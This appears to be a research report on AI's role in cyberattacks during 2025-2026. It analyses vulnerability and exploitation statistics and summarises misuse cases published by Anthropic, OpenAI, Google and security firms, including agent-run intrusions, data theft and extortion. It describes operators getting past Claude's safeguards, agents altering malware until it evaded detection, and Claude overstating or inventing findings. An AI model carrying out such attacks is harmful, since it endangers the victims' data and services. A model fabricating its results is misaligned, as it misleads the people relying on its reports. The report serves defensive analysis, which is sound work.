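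Some defences work without finding each flaw in time. In October, Claude flagged 493 issues in 25 open-source projects to help reduce their attack surface, the code that an attacker can reach. The researcher Halvar Flake called this "the one thing that reliably works" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). Such changes also reach users through updates, but once installed they can protect against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The hospital can do something similar today by switching off remote access for everyone who doesn't need it.

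## Statistics on disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities

Monthly disclosures of software vulnerabilities more than doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740, according to a Google study described in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). In September, experts still expected about 96,000 new CVEs for the whole year, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), another news report on the study. The total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

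If these discoveries are helping attackers, the number of exploited vulnerabilities should rise too. It has risen, but by much less, and two detailed studies interpreted the increase differently. In July, VulnCheck, the company whose researcher criticised Project Glasswing, judged that AI discovery was overhyped relative to the evidence then available and that its impact had been "real but modest". In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

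### VulnCheck's count and Google's

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 vulnerabilities whose exploitation first became known between January and June 2026. This was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%. Attackers exploited roughly 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, about as many as in the comparable periods of 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

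Garrity also combined two lists of vulnerabilities credited to AI, one of Anthropic's findings and one from a research project at Berkeley. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities listed (1.3%), compared with 1.4% of all vulnerabilities, so he saw no sign that AI-found flaws were more likely to be exploited.

That comparison is inexact because the 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws, including old ones, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. It implies about 35,400 new CVEs. Attackers exploited about 200 of those (0.6%) within a month, and VulnCheck's breakdown by age implies that they had exploited at most 1% by the end of June. AI-found flaws may therefore have been exploited somewhat more often than other new ones. But 14 cases are consistent with a true rate between 0.7% and 2.2%, and some of the flaws on the AI lists may have been public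 for longer.

Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two-thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6. If vulnerabilities are exploited independently, the 95% interval for this increase is 31% to 112%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. VulnCheck's smaller increase could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from a 3% fall to a 25% rise.

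Most of the growth in Google's count came from n-days, flaws that were already public. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, which accounts for three of the seven extra exploited flaws each month. However, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 22 zero-days in August alone. If the average of 11 includes August, the first seven months averaged only about nine. One month is weak evidence of a trend, partly because attackers often use several zero-days together.

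The growth was also confined to serious flaws. Google rated 28 of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2025 as high risk, and 75 of those exploited in the first eight months of 2026. The others numbered 99 in 2025 and 66 in 2026, or 8.25 a month in both periods. Google's ratings involve some judgement, but a high rating means that attackers can do notable damage without first overcoming a major obstacle. A hospital has more reason to worry about an increase in high-risk flaws than about the same increase in minor ones.

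### Why the totals differ

VulnCheck's total averages about 83 exploited vulnerabilities a month, more than four times Google's monthly average. Much of the gap is due to older flaws. Greig describes Google's total as covering flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the eight months. VulnCheck includes flaws of any age if the first evidence of exploitation appeared during its six months. Of its 495 flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year, including 55 for more than four years. VulnCheck's average falls to 58 a month if flaws over a year old are excluded, and to 32 if only those exploited within a month of publication are counted.

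The two organisations also watch different parts of the internet. VulnCheck draws on a wide range of sources, and 79 of them were each the first to report at least one of the 495 flaws it lists. A third of the flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons. Google Threat Intelligence Group bases its yearly review of zero-days on its own investigations and on public reports it considers reliable.

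The word "exploited" has no single meaning. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers as decoys, and attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against them. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list of exploited flaws. An attack on a decoy proves that someone is using a working exploit, but not that anyone has broken into a real system.

Other counts for the first half of 2026 vary just as widely. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* puts its own total at 239 and CISA's at 82. Cisco's threat-research unit, Talos, explains in *Less panic patching, more precision* that CISA is conservative about what it includes and depends largely on what US federal bodies can see. The security company Rapid7 counted 40 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the second quarter.

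| Organisation | Period in 2026 | Exploited vulnerabilities | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 | 83 |
| Flashpoint | January to June | 239 | 40 |
| Google | January to August | 141 | 18 |
| CISA | January to June | 82 | 14 |
| Rapid7 | April to June | 40 | 13 |

Comparing each organisation's figures with its own earlier ones is a safer way to identify a trend, provided that it has not changed its methods or started using many more sources. A difference between VulnCheck's figure for one year and Google's for the next does not establish a trend.

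VulnCheck's data end in June, but Project Glasswing began only in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI launched their large bug-hunting programmes in May, according to The Next Web. Talos has tracked additions to CISA's list through the year. *The Q1 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026) found them roughly in line with 2025, and *Don't swing at everything* reported a 13% rise by the middle of the year. By October the rise Talos found had reached 37%, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. If each figure compares the year so far with the same months of 2025, most of the increase came after VulnCheck's period ended.

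By contrast, Rapid7's count of newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity barely changed between the second quarter and the third, when it was 43 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's scepticism was reasonable given the figures up to June, but the later data from Google and CISA make it harder to argue that exploitation is flat.

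Both studies probably also undercount exploitation of the newest flaws, because evidence takes time to emerge. In VulnCheck's list, 61% of the flaws had been public for more than a month before evidence of exploitation appeared. A flaw published in late August had only days to enter Google's total, compared with eight months for one published in January. This matters more than usual in 2026, because about 35% of the disclosures in Google's period came in its last two months. Google found that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the year's vulnerabilities, or one in 431, but this share will probably rise as more evidence emerges.

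### How the exploited share can fall while attacks increase

BeyondTrust makes the kind of remote-access software that the invented hospital runs. An AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in this software that allowed outsiders to run commands without logging in. After the flaw became public in February 2026, Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more groups within seven. Between them, the six groups gained higher privileges, stole data and installed malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency. Even an organisation that met CISA's three-day deadline might only just have patched in time.

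This case adds only one to a count of exploited vulnerabilities, no matter how many groups used the flaw or how many organisations they attacked. According to Hinton, Talos argues that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and then reuse the same ones. That would explain why exploitation has not kept pace with disclosure, since a gang that can already break into most of the hospitals it targets would gain little from more flaws.

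The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can therefore fall while attacks become more common. In the table below, the first three rows follow from VulnCheck's percentages, and the number of organisations attacked through each vulnerability is invented.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs published | 24,400 | 35,400 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 450 | 495 |
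| Exploited share | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Organisations attacked per exploited vulnerability (invented) | 20 | 30 |
| Total attacks | 9,000 | 14,850 |

The exploited share falls by about a quarter while the number of attacks rises by 65%. If there had been 15 organisations per flaw in 2026 instead of 30, attacks would have fallen by 17.5%, and the exploited share would still have been 1.4%. The share depends heavily on how many harmless or obscure flaws researchers publish, which isn't directly related to how active attackers are.

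Microsoft's monthly updates are an extreme example of the rise in disclosed vulnerabilities. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that the company averaged about 100 vulnerabilities a month before June, but that its September update covered 975 and its October update 1,415. Hinton reports that attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws by the time of Talos's count. The exploited share fell from 0.31% to 0.07%, but this does not show that the risk fell, because a single flaw in Windows can expose more organisations than hundreds of flaws in little-used programs.

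### Time from disclosure to exploitation

VulnCheck's median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But in the same report, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%, which suggests that attackers have not become a third faster.

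The breakdown by age suggests that the median dropped anyway because very old flaws made up less of the list. The share of flaws more than two years old fell from 26% in 2025 to 19% in the first half of 2026, while the share exploited within a month of publication barely changed, from 38% to 39%. This shift lowers the median even if nobody writes exploits any faster. Better detection would also lower the median, because VulnCheck dates exploitation from the first evidence of it, which may appear long after the first attack.

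Rapid7 found a much shorter average delay between disclosure and exploitation, three days in the third quarter of 2026, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week, Pogorelec reports. Rapid7 looked only at newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, and 34 of the 43 required neither a login nor any action by a user. Mandiant's estimate is lower still, at minus seven days, because Mandiant counts from the release of the patch and includes zero-days.

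These three figures are compatible, since each describes a different set of flaws. The 80-day median is the least useful to the hospital, because if its IT team took it as the time available for patching, it would be too late for half of the flaws on VulnCheck's list. At least 191 of the 495 were exploited within 31 days, before an organisation that needs 43 days would have finished patching.

### Whether AI caused the change

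AI could affect these statistics by finding more flaws or by helping attackers exploit them, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. In the BeyondTrust case, Hacktron's AI agent found the flaw, but Google's account does not establish whether the attackers used AI to write their exploits. It is also unclear whether any of the attackers would have found the flaw if the agent had not.

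AI has very probably contributed to the rise in disclosures. Talos attributes much of the rise to frontier models, which are finding vulnerabilities in code accumulated over decades. It expects the surge to level off as the models exhaust this backlog and software makers begin to check new code before release. Discoveries of an earlier class of programming error followed a similar pattern, peaking in 2005 after researchers first recognised the class in 2000.

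But disclosures were already rising quickly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Greig reports that submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists several other causes for the rise, including organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished flaws, more security advisories on GitHub, and closer inspection of open-source projects that few people had examined before. Garrity links a 2024 jump in exploited CVEs to companies that began assigning many more CVEs to WordPress add-ons.

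Nobody can calculate AI's share of the increase from the public catalogue. VulnCheck's percentages imply about 11,000 more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, roughly ten times the 1,061 on Garrity's AI lists. Either AI found only a small part of the extra flaws, or most of its discoveries are not credited to AI. Markovic reports that Google thinks public data undercount AI discoveries, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE.

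Half of the flaws that Google considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes much of this difference to researchers, who tend to point AI agents at important infrastructure. If attackers exploit AI-found flaws more often, the reason may be the software researchers chose to examine rather than anything particular to AI. Google regards the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

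There is less evidence about attackers' own use of AI. Google suggests that they may be using language models to compare patches and turn public flaws into exploits, which would fit the growth in n-days. The company has since described one system that did this without human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*), but a single system can't account for a rise across the whole internet. Google had also observed during 2025 that Chinese state-linked groups were becoming faster at developing exploits and sharing them with otherwise separate groups. Such sharing could explain, without AI, why several groups exploited the same flaw within days.

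AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. Its share of actual attacks could be higher, because investigators often can't tell from a victim's computers whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code, or lower, because an attack that involves AI is more likely to attract a report. Counts of exploit code on public websites are no better as a measure. VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for 2025. However, *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) found that fake AI-written exploits had become common and that many of the collections contained no exploit code.

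Better records could resolve some of these uncertainties. If each CVE had a standard field for how the flaw was found, researchers could see how much of the growth in disclosures comes from AI. They could also track each month's CVEs for the same length of time, say 90 days, so that recent flaws did not look safer merely because attackers had had less time to use them. A fixed set of decoy computers would help researchers distinguish an increase in attacks from an improvement in detection, and would record how often attackers used each flaw.

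It would be harder to establish whether AI wrote a particular exploit. AI companies could match their records of suspicious accounts with the code that investigators recover from victims, but these records would not cover anyone running an open-weight model privately. Comparing types of software might be more informative. If AI analysis of patches is speeding up attacks, the delay before exploitation should shrink most for programs whose patches are easy to compare, and it should shrink soon after capable models become available. If groups are simply sharing exploits more quickly, the delay should shrink for other software too, and the timing should have no particular connection to model releases.

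## Misuse reported by AI companies

The companies that run AI models have records of what their users asked for and what the models did, but they know much less about what happened to the victims. Investigators who have only a victim's computers to examine don't have these records.

### What an AI company can see

When the gang attacking the invented hospital uses an AI agent, the company running the model receives the gang's instructions, the agent's commands and the output from the hospital's machines. If the agent sorts stolen patient files, those pass through the company's systems too. The company may also learn things that a forensic investigator could not, such as which other hospitals the gang considered.

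If a ransomware gang uses an AI company's model to attack a hospital, the company does not see what the gang does by hand, with another company's model, or with an open-weight model on the gang's own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat actors may use different models at different points in an operation. Once the company bans the gang's account, it can no longer see any of the attack. It would have to find out from the hospital, the police or the news whether the hospital paid the ransom or postponed any surgery.

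Stolen accounts also make it harder to tell who is misusing a model. Business customers reach a model through an access key, and anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an attacker who ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys.

The cases that companies publish are also unusual. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, and warns that its cases aren't typical misuse. A better guide to ordinary misuse is a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. The most common use was making attack tools such as malware, at 67.3% of the accounts, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the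 study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The study doesn't cover accounts that Anthropic failed to catch.

### From routine help to extortion

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first reports of this kind in February 2024. They had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models for research, translation, fixing code and drafting text that could be used for phishing. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave hackers little they could not get from ordinary tools, and Microsoft had found no significant attack that relied on the models it monitored.

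OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that by October 2025 the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including ones involved in scams and propaganda as well as hacking. The hackers still used ChatGPT mainly as an assistant. OpenAI (2025) banned a cluster of accounts that had used it for phishing and for writing short programs while targeting Taiwan's semiconductor industry, apparently for Chinese intelligence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who used it to refine malware, and OpenAI found Korean-language accounts doing similar work. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that such groups were "building AI into their existing workflows, rather than building new workflows around AI".

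In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. It called the attacker GTG-2002, where GTG stands for "generative threat group". Claude looked for exposed remote-access systems, collected passwords, helped the attacker move through networks and chose which files to take. It then studied the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote each victim an alarming ransom note.

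The attacker, GTG-2002, threatened to publish the victims' data instead of encrypting it, so the victims could keep working. Its demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000. Most ransomware victims in Verizon's data paid nothing, so the demands are weak evidence of what GTG-2002 earned.

The GTG-2002 operation falls in the middle of the three-level scale of automation, because Claude carried out the work while a person directed it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) makes the same point when it compares GTG-2002 with the next group Anthropic found.

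### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

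The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group broke into 10% to 17% of its targets.

The operators had built a program that divided each attack into small jobs, gave these to several copies of Claude, and tracked the results for days at a time. After getting past Claude's safeguards, the operators mainly chose the targets and approved the move from one phase to the next.

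| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Exploration | Mapped several targets' systems at once and looked for weaknesses | Almost nothing |
| Break-in | Researched a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, then used it | Approved the attack before it went ahead |
| Movement through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Authorised the use of stolen passwords and entry to sensitive systems |
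| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Record-keeping | Wrote up the attack so that it could resume later | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic gives timings for two of these phases. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on the review. The two reviews add up to seven to 30 minutes. At 30 minutes per attack, one operator could approve 16 such attacks in an eight-hour day.

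The operators had to spend extra time checking every result, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The critics and Anthropic's answers

Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Several security specialists doubted that figure, and some doubted the whole account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get the models to do things nobody else could.

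The researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators. These are traces, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders can't check whether the break-ins happened as described or whether the Chinese state was behind them. Anthropic said that it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which could help the victims but doesn't let others check its account. The company seems to have changed its practice since then. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for most of the hacking groups it names, though it adds none for GTG-1002.

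The 80–90% figure is harder to defend. Anthropic applies it to both "tactical operations" and "tactical work", and says that people contributed 10–20% of "total effort". These are different quantities. In the two examples with timings, people supplied about 3–5% of the working time, if the shortest human time is paired with the shortest machine time and the longest with the longest. The 80–90% must therefore measure something other than working time, or include other phases in which people did more.

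As evidence, Anthropic cites the speed and volume of requests, and how much data Claude read compared with how little text it wrote. The comparison of reading and writing is more persuasive, because a person who wants advice needs an answer to read, whereas a model working through stolen files can read a lot and write very little. Speed shows only that something was automated. Anthropic's announcement first mentioned thousands of requests per second, but the company soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which an ordinary scanning program can send without any AI.

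Neither observation gives a percentage, and the company could measure only the work that passed through Claude. Suppose Claude did 90 hours of work and the company recorded people doing another 10. Claude's share would be 90%. If the operators also spent 60 hours elsewhere building their program and checking results, Claude's share of the whole operation would be 56%. The campaign was clearly far more automated than the cases of 2024, but the estimate of 80–90% is best read as covering only the work the company could see.

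Beaumont also thought that defenders had little new to fear, since existing security products should recognise the freely available tools that the group used. Anthropic's report also says that the group relied on standard open-source software, and that its custom work was mostly limited to connecting that software to Claude. But the report argues that if an attack like this requires no rare tools, less skilled groups will soon be able to copy it.

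Both arguments can be right. A hospital with well-run security software might have stopped GTG-1002, but it would still be worse off if ten times as many groups could now attempt the same kind of attack. Later cases could at least test Anthropic's prediction.

### Six more groups in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report names six groups that used Claude for hacking between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the report, every kind of attacker the company investigated had adopted the approach it first saw in GTG-1002, in some cases using publicly available software that provides much of the same tooling.

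The most capable of the six is GTG-20006, whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly Ukrainian and European government bodies and companies that make military drones. The group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents kept altering the malware until it went undetected. Defenders have long relied on forcing attackers to rebuild their tools by hand, and agents that do this work would make rebuilding much easier. Anthropic says attackers can outpace new detections this way "at least in theory", so it is unclear how often the group managed it. Microsoft independently described one of the group's methods, which involved hotel wifi, in July 2026, and this gives Anthropic's account some outside support.

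Anthropic suspects that the criminals in GTG-50014 belong to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. After breaking into one software supplier, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep people signed in, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, they went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current in customers' car chargers, but no evidence is given beyond their claim.

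GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers that included two undergraduates. They had agents search network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The agents tested each exploit on laboratory copies of the product before keeping it. Other groups had also automated such checks. GTG-50020's agents retested each finding to see whether it gave working access, and GTG-50029 compared the findings of different AI models. Invented results, which slowed GTG-1002, may therefore have become less of an obstacle within a year.

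The reported case closest to an attack on political institutions involved a single French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029. This person targeted 42 organisations, including political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a site on the dark web where anyone could search for people connected with a particular political movement.

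The table below includes these six groups and the two from 2025. It lists the harm as Anthropic reported it, and few of the victims have been named.

| Group | Actor | Degree of automation | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | A criminal | Did tasks under a person's direction | Data theft from at least 17 organisations |
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Did most tasks, with people approving each phase | A handful of intrusions |
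| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group | Did tasks against targets that people chose, with some scheduled theft | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage group | Searched for flaws unattended; people joined in the intrusions | Theft of student and citizen records |
| GTG-50014 | Criminals | Ran for hours or days with little supervision | Over a terabyte from one company, and data on many suppliers' customers |
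| GTG-50020 | A criminal | Ran for hours or days with little supervision | 26 gigabytes from one victim; an AI supplier's access keys |
| GTG-50021 | Criminals | Not stated | Theft of login details from people who thought they were buying cheap access to Claude |
| GTG-50029 | A hacktivist | Ran for hours or days with little supervision | Access to at least 14 organisations |

Four of the eight attackers were criminals, three were espionage groups and one was a hacktivist. In three cases, AI ran long stretches of the attack almost alone, though people chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results. In four others, people directed or approved the main steps. All eight attackers stole data or gained access to systems, but Anthropic does not report that any victim had to stop providing a service.

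The more automated attacks did not cause more damage. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. Automation lowered the cost of each attack, which makes it worthwhile to attack targets that previously were not, and these may well include regional hospitals.

Anthropic also concludes that skill no longer separates state groups from criminals. Its records can't establish that, because they don't show what the attackers could have done without Claude. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters had both carried out successful intrusions for years before they used AI agents. The hacktivist is better evidence, since one person did work that would normally take a team, but that person's earlier ability is unknown.

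None of the six used Anthropic's most capable models. The company found that all the hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. In attacks on about 30 AI companies over four days, GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what criminals could do with a model that completes AISI's hardest cyber range.

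OpenAI's threat reports of 2026 deal mainly with scams and influence operations rather than hacking. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covers both, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) followed in June. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on 8 October and concerns two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The lack of hacking cases in these reports does not mean that hackers had stopped using OpenAI's models.

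### The theft of Mexican government data

In February 2026, the Israeli security company Gambit Security announced that someone had used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government agencies and steal tax and voter information. An early report, Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), stated that the attacks began in December and lasted about a month. According to Live Science, Gambit later found that they had continued until mid-February and involved nine agencies.

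Claude found weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes Gambit's chief strategy officer as saying that ChatGPT produced thousands of reports listing which systems to attack next and which passwords to use. Gambit counted at least 20 security flaws that the attacker exploited. A person read the reports and chose what to do, so this was again the middle degree of automation.

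There is good evidence that the attacker misused the models. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reproduces an account in which Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Check Point, another security company, explains that Gambit also had material from the attacker's own servers. Such material can show which commands the attacker ran and what they returned. The AI-written reports in it deserve less trust, because Claude often exaggerated its successes for GTG-1002.

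The scale of the theft is less certain. Gambit claimed that the attacker had stolen 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure, if correct, must include companies, people who have died or several records for the same person. Engadget reported in February that Mexico's national electoral institute and the state government of Jalisco had both denied any breach. Victims have reasons to deny a breach, and some discover one only months later, but Gambit, which had announced $61 million in funding about a week before, also had an interest in the publicity.

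Accounts also differ on whether the attacker was a single operator, as Check Point describes, or a small group, as Live Science reports. This affects judgments of how much AI helped, since an attack on nine agencies would be far more remarkable for one person than for a group.

If Gambit is right about the theft, this is the largest known AI-assisted attack on public institutions. Gambit reported stolen data, but did not claim that the attack stopped the tax authority from collecting taxes or disrupted an election. The harm would fall mostly on citizens, who can't change their date of birth or tax history as they could a stolen password. The number of stolen records doesn't show whether citizens now trust the agencies less.

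The case also shows that a count of AI-assisted attacks based only on the companies' reports would be incomplete. It falls within the period covered by Anthropic's September 2026 report, but neither that report nor OpenAI's reports of February, June and October include it. Each company had access to only part of the attack, and connecting the two parts required material from the attacker's servers.

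Banning the accounts may not have ended the campaign. Since then, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has tracked what appears to be the same activity. The attackers obtained new security certificates for their servers on 27 February, the week of Gambit's announcement, and again in April and June.

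## Attacks reported by incident responders and national agencies

Victims of an intrusion may hire incident responders to work out what happened. Responders examine the victim's computers and sometimes a server that the attacker used, so they can often establish what the attacker stole or damaged. They can also find attacks that AI companies cannot detect. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of running open-weight models inside cloud systems the group had broken into, which would have kept its requests out of any AI company's records.

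Without such records, responders have to infer what AI did from the traces it left, and some traces are much better evidence than others.

### How investigators infer that AI was used

The most convincing traces of AI use are files that an attacker wrote for an AI agent, because such files have little use except to direct one. According to CyberInsider, Google found instructions and memory files for agents on an attacker's server that was exposed to the internet. The system later became a dashboard that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets.

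Some malicious programs contact a language model while they run, which is equally clear evidence of AI use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes an Android spying program that sent a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models, then tapped where the model's output specified. Investigators could see the instructions to the model in the program's code.

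More often, investigators have only the style of the code as evidence of AI use. Malware that Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations contained comments identifying blocks of code that did nothing. Another program in the same operations had 32 separate checks for whether the computer was set to daylight saving time. Google concluded that a model had written the useless code as camouflage. The comments are persuasive evidence because a person would be unlikely to label their own camouflage. But many ordinary programmers now use AI, so an AI style shows only that a model wrote the code, and the attacker may have planned everything else. The absence of that style shows even less, since an attacker can ask the model to leave out the comments.

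An attacker's behavior is usually the weakest evidence that AI carried out an attack. In mid-November 2026, an intruder took data on about 8,000 users from the University of Lugano in Switzerland. Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reports that Alan Valnegri, the university's operations director, blamed an automated agent because the logs showed the attacker opening all the files at the same time. An ordinary script can also do that. Suppose AI agents carry out a fifth of such thefts and always open all the files at the same time, and half of the other thieves use a script that does the same. Simultaneous access would raise the probability that an agent was responsible only from 20% to 33%.

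### Google's reports in 2026

The Threat Intelligence Group at Google, which owns the incident-response firm Mandiant, regularly reports on how attackers use AI. Its May, September and November 2026 reports each include a case in which AI did more of the work than in the previous one.

| Report | Target | Outcome | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Users of a popular administration tool | No known victims, because Google found the exploit first | Cybercriminals whom Google did not name |
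| September | One organisation's cloud systems, then other organisations' accounts | Theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours | A suspected criminal with a financial motive |
| November | French media, entertainment and education websites | Unauthorised access to an unstated number of organisations | Russian speakers, judging by comments in the code |

In the May case, several criminals were planning a mass attack using a zero-day. The flaw let an intruder with a valid password skip the second step of logging in, such as entering a code from a phone. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks this "may have prevented" the attack.

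Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that a model had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. There is good evidence that a model helped with the writing. The exploit came with tutorial-like explanations and a severity score that nobody had assigned, which a model seemed to have made up. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so it could not look up their requests.

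The evidence that a model found the flaw is less direct. Google points out that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a type that language models spot well and older automated tools tend to miss. But people also find such mistakes, so the criminals could have found this one by hand and asked a model only to write the exploit. The difference matters to the invented hospital because a model that finds zero-days could help gangs that have no flaw to use, whereas one that only writes exploits helps gangs that already have one.

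The September case came from a Mandiant investigation of an attack in the second quarter. An intruder broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then gave a coding chatbot written instructions for collecting credentials from other organisations. According to Riley, the agents handled errors on their own, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

CyberInsider reports that the only new thing Google saw was how quickly and independently the agents combined known techniques. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be more than five a minute, but conventional programs can work faster. The agents probably helped most by continuing when something failed, which would once have required an operator.

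The harm is hard to judge from the number of credentials, because one company can own hundreds of them and some may have been out of date. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes Google's chief analyst John Hultquist, who predicts that criminals will prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

The November case involved the system that turned newly published patches into exploits. Otto reports that victim data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to the French websites. The Russian comments included a note on where to enter the access keys for AI services. They are weak evidence of who carried out the attacks, because their writer may have sold or given the program to someone else. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) leaves open whether a Russian speaker developed the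 system, operated it or did both. Google did not name a group or a state.

The server also held a program for removing rival attackers' backdoors. Whoever wrote it evidently expected to find websites so poorly protected that other criminals had already broken in.

Google's November report also covered an August campaign against customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print-management software. The attackers used language models to test known flaws and draw up lists of targets. They then attacked hundreds of organisations, far more than the 30 or so targeted by GTG-1002, the espionage group that Anthropic exposed in 2025.

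### What "first" means

Google believes the November case is the first attack that AI ran without human involvement at any stage. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, was more cautious, telling Information Age it was the "first example that we identified". Other investigators may have seen earlier cases without publishing them, and some attacks leave no evidence.

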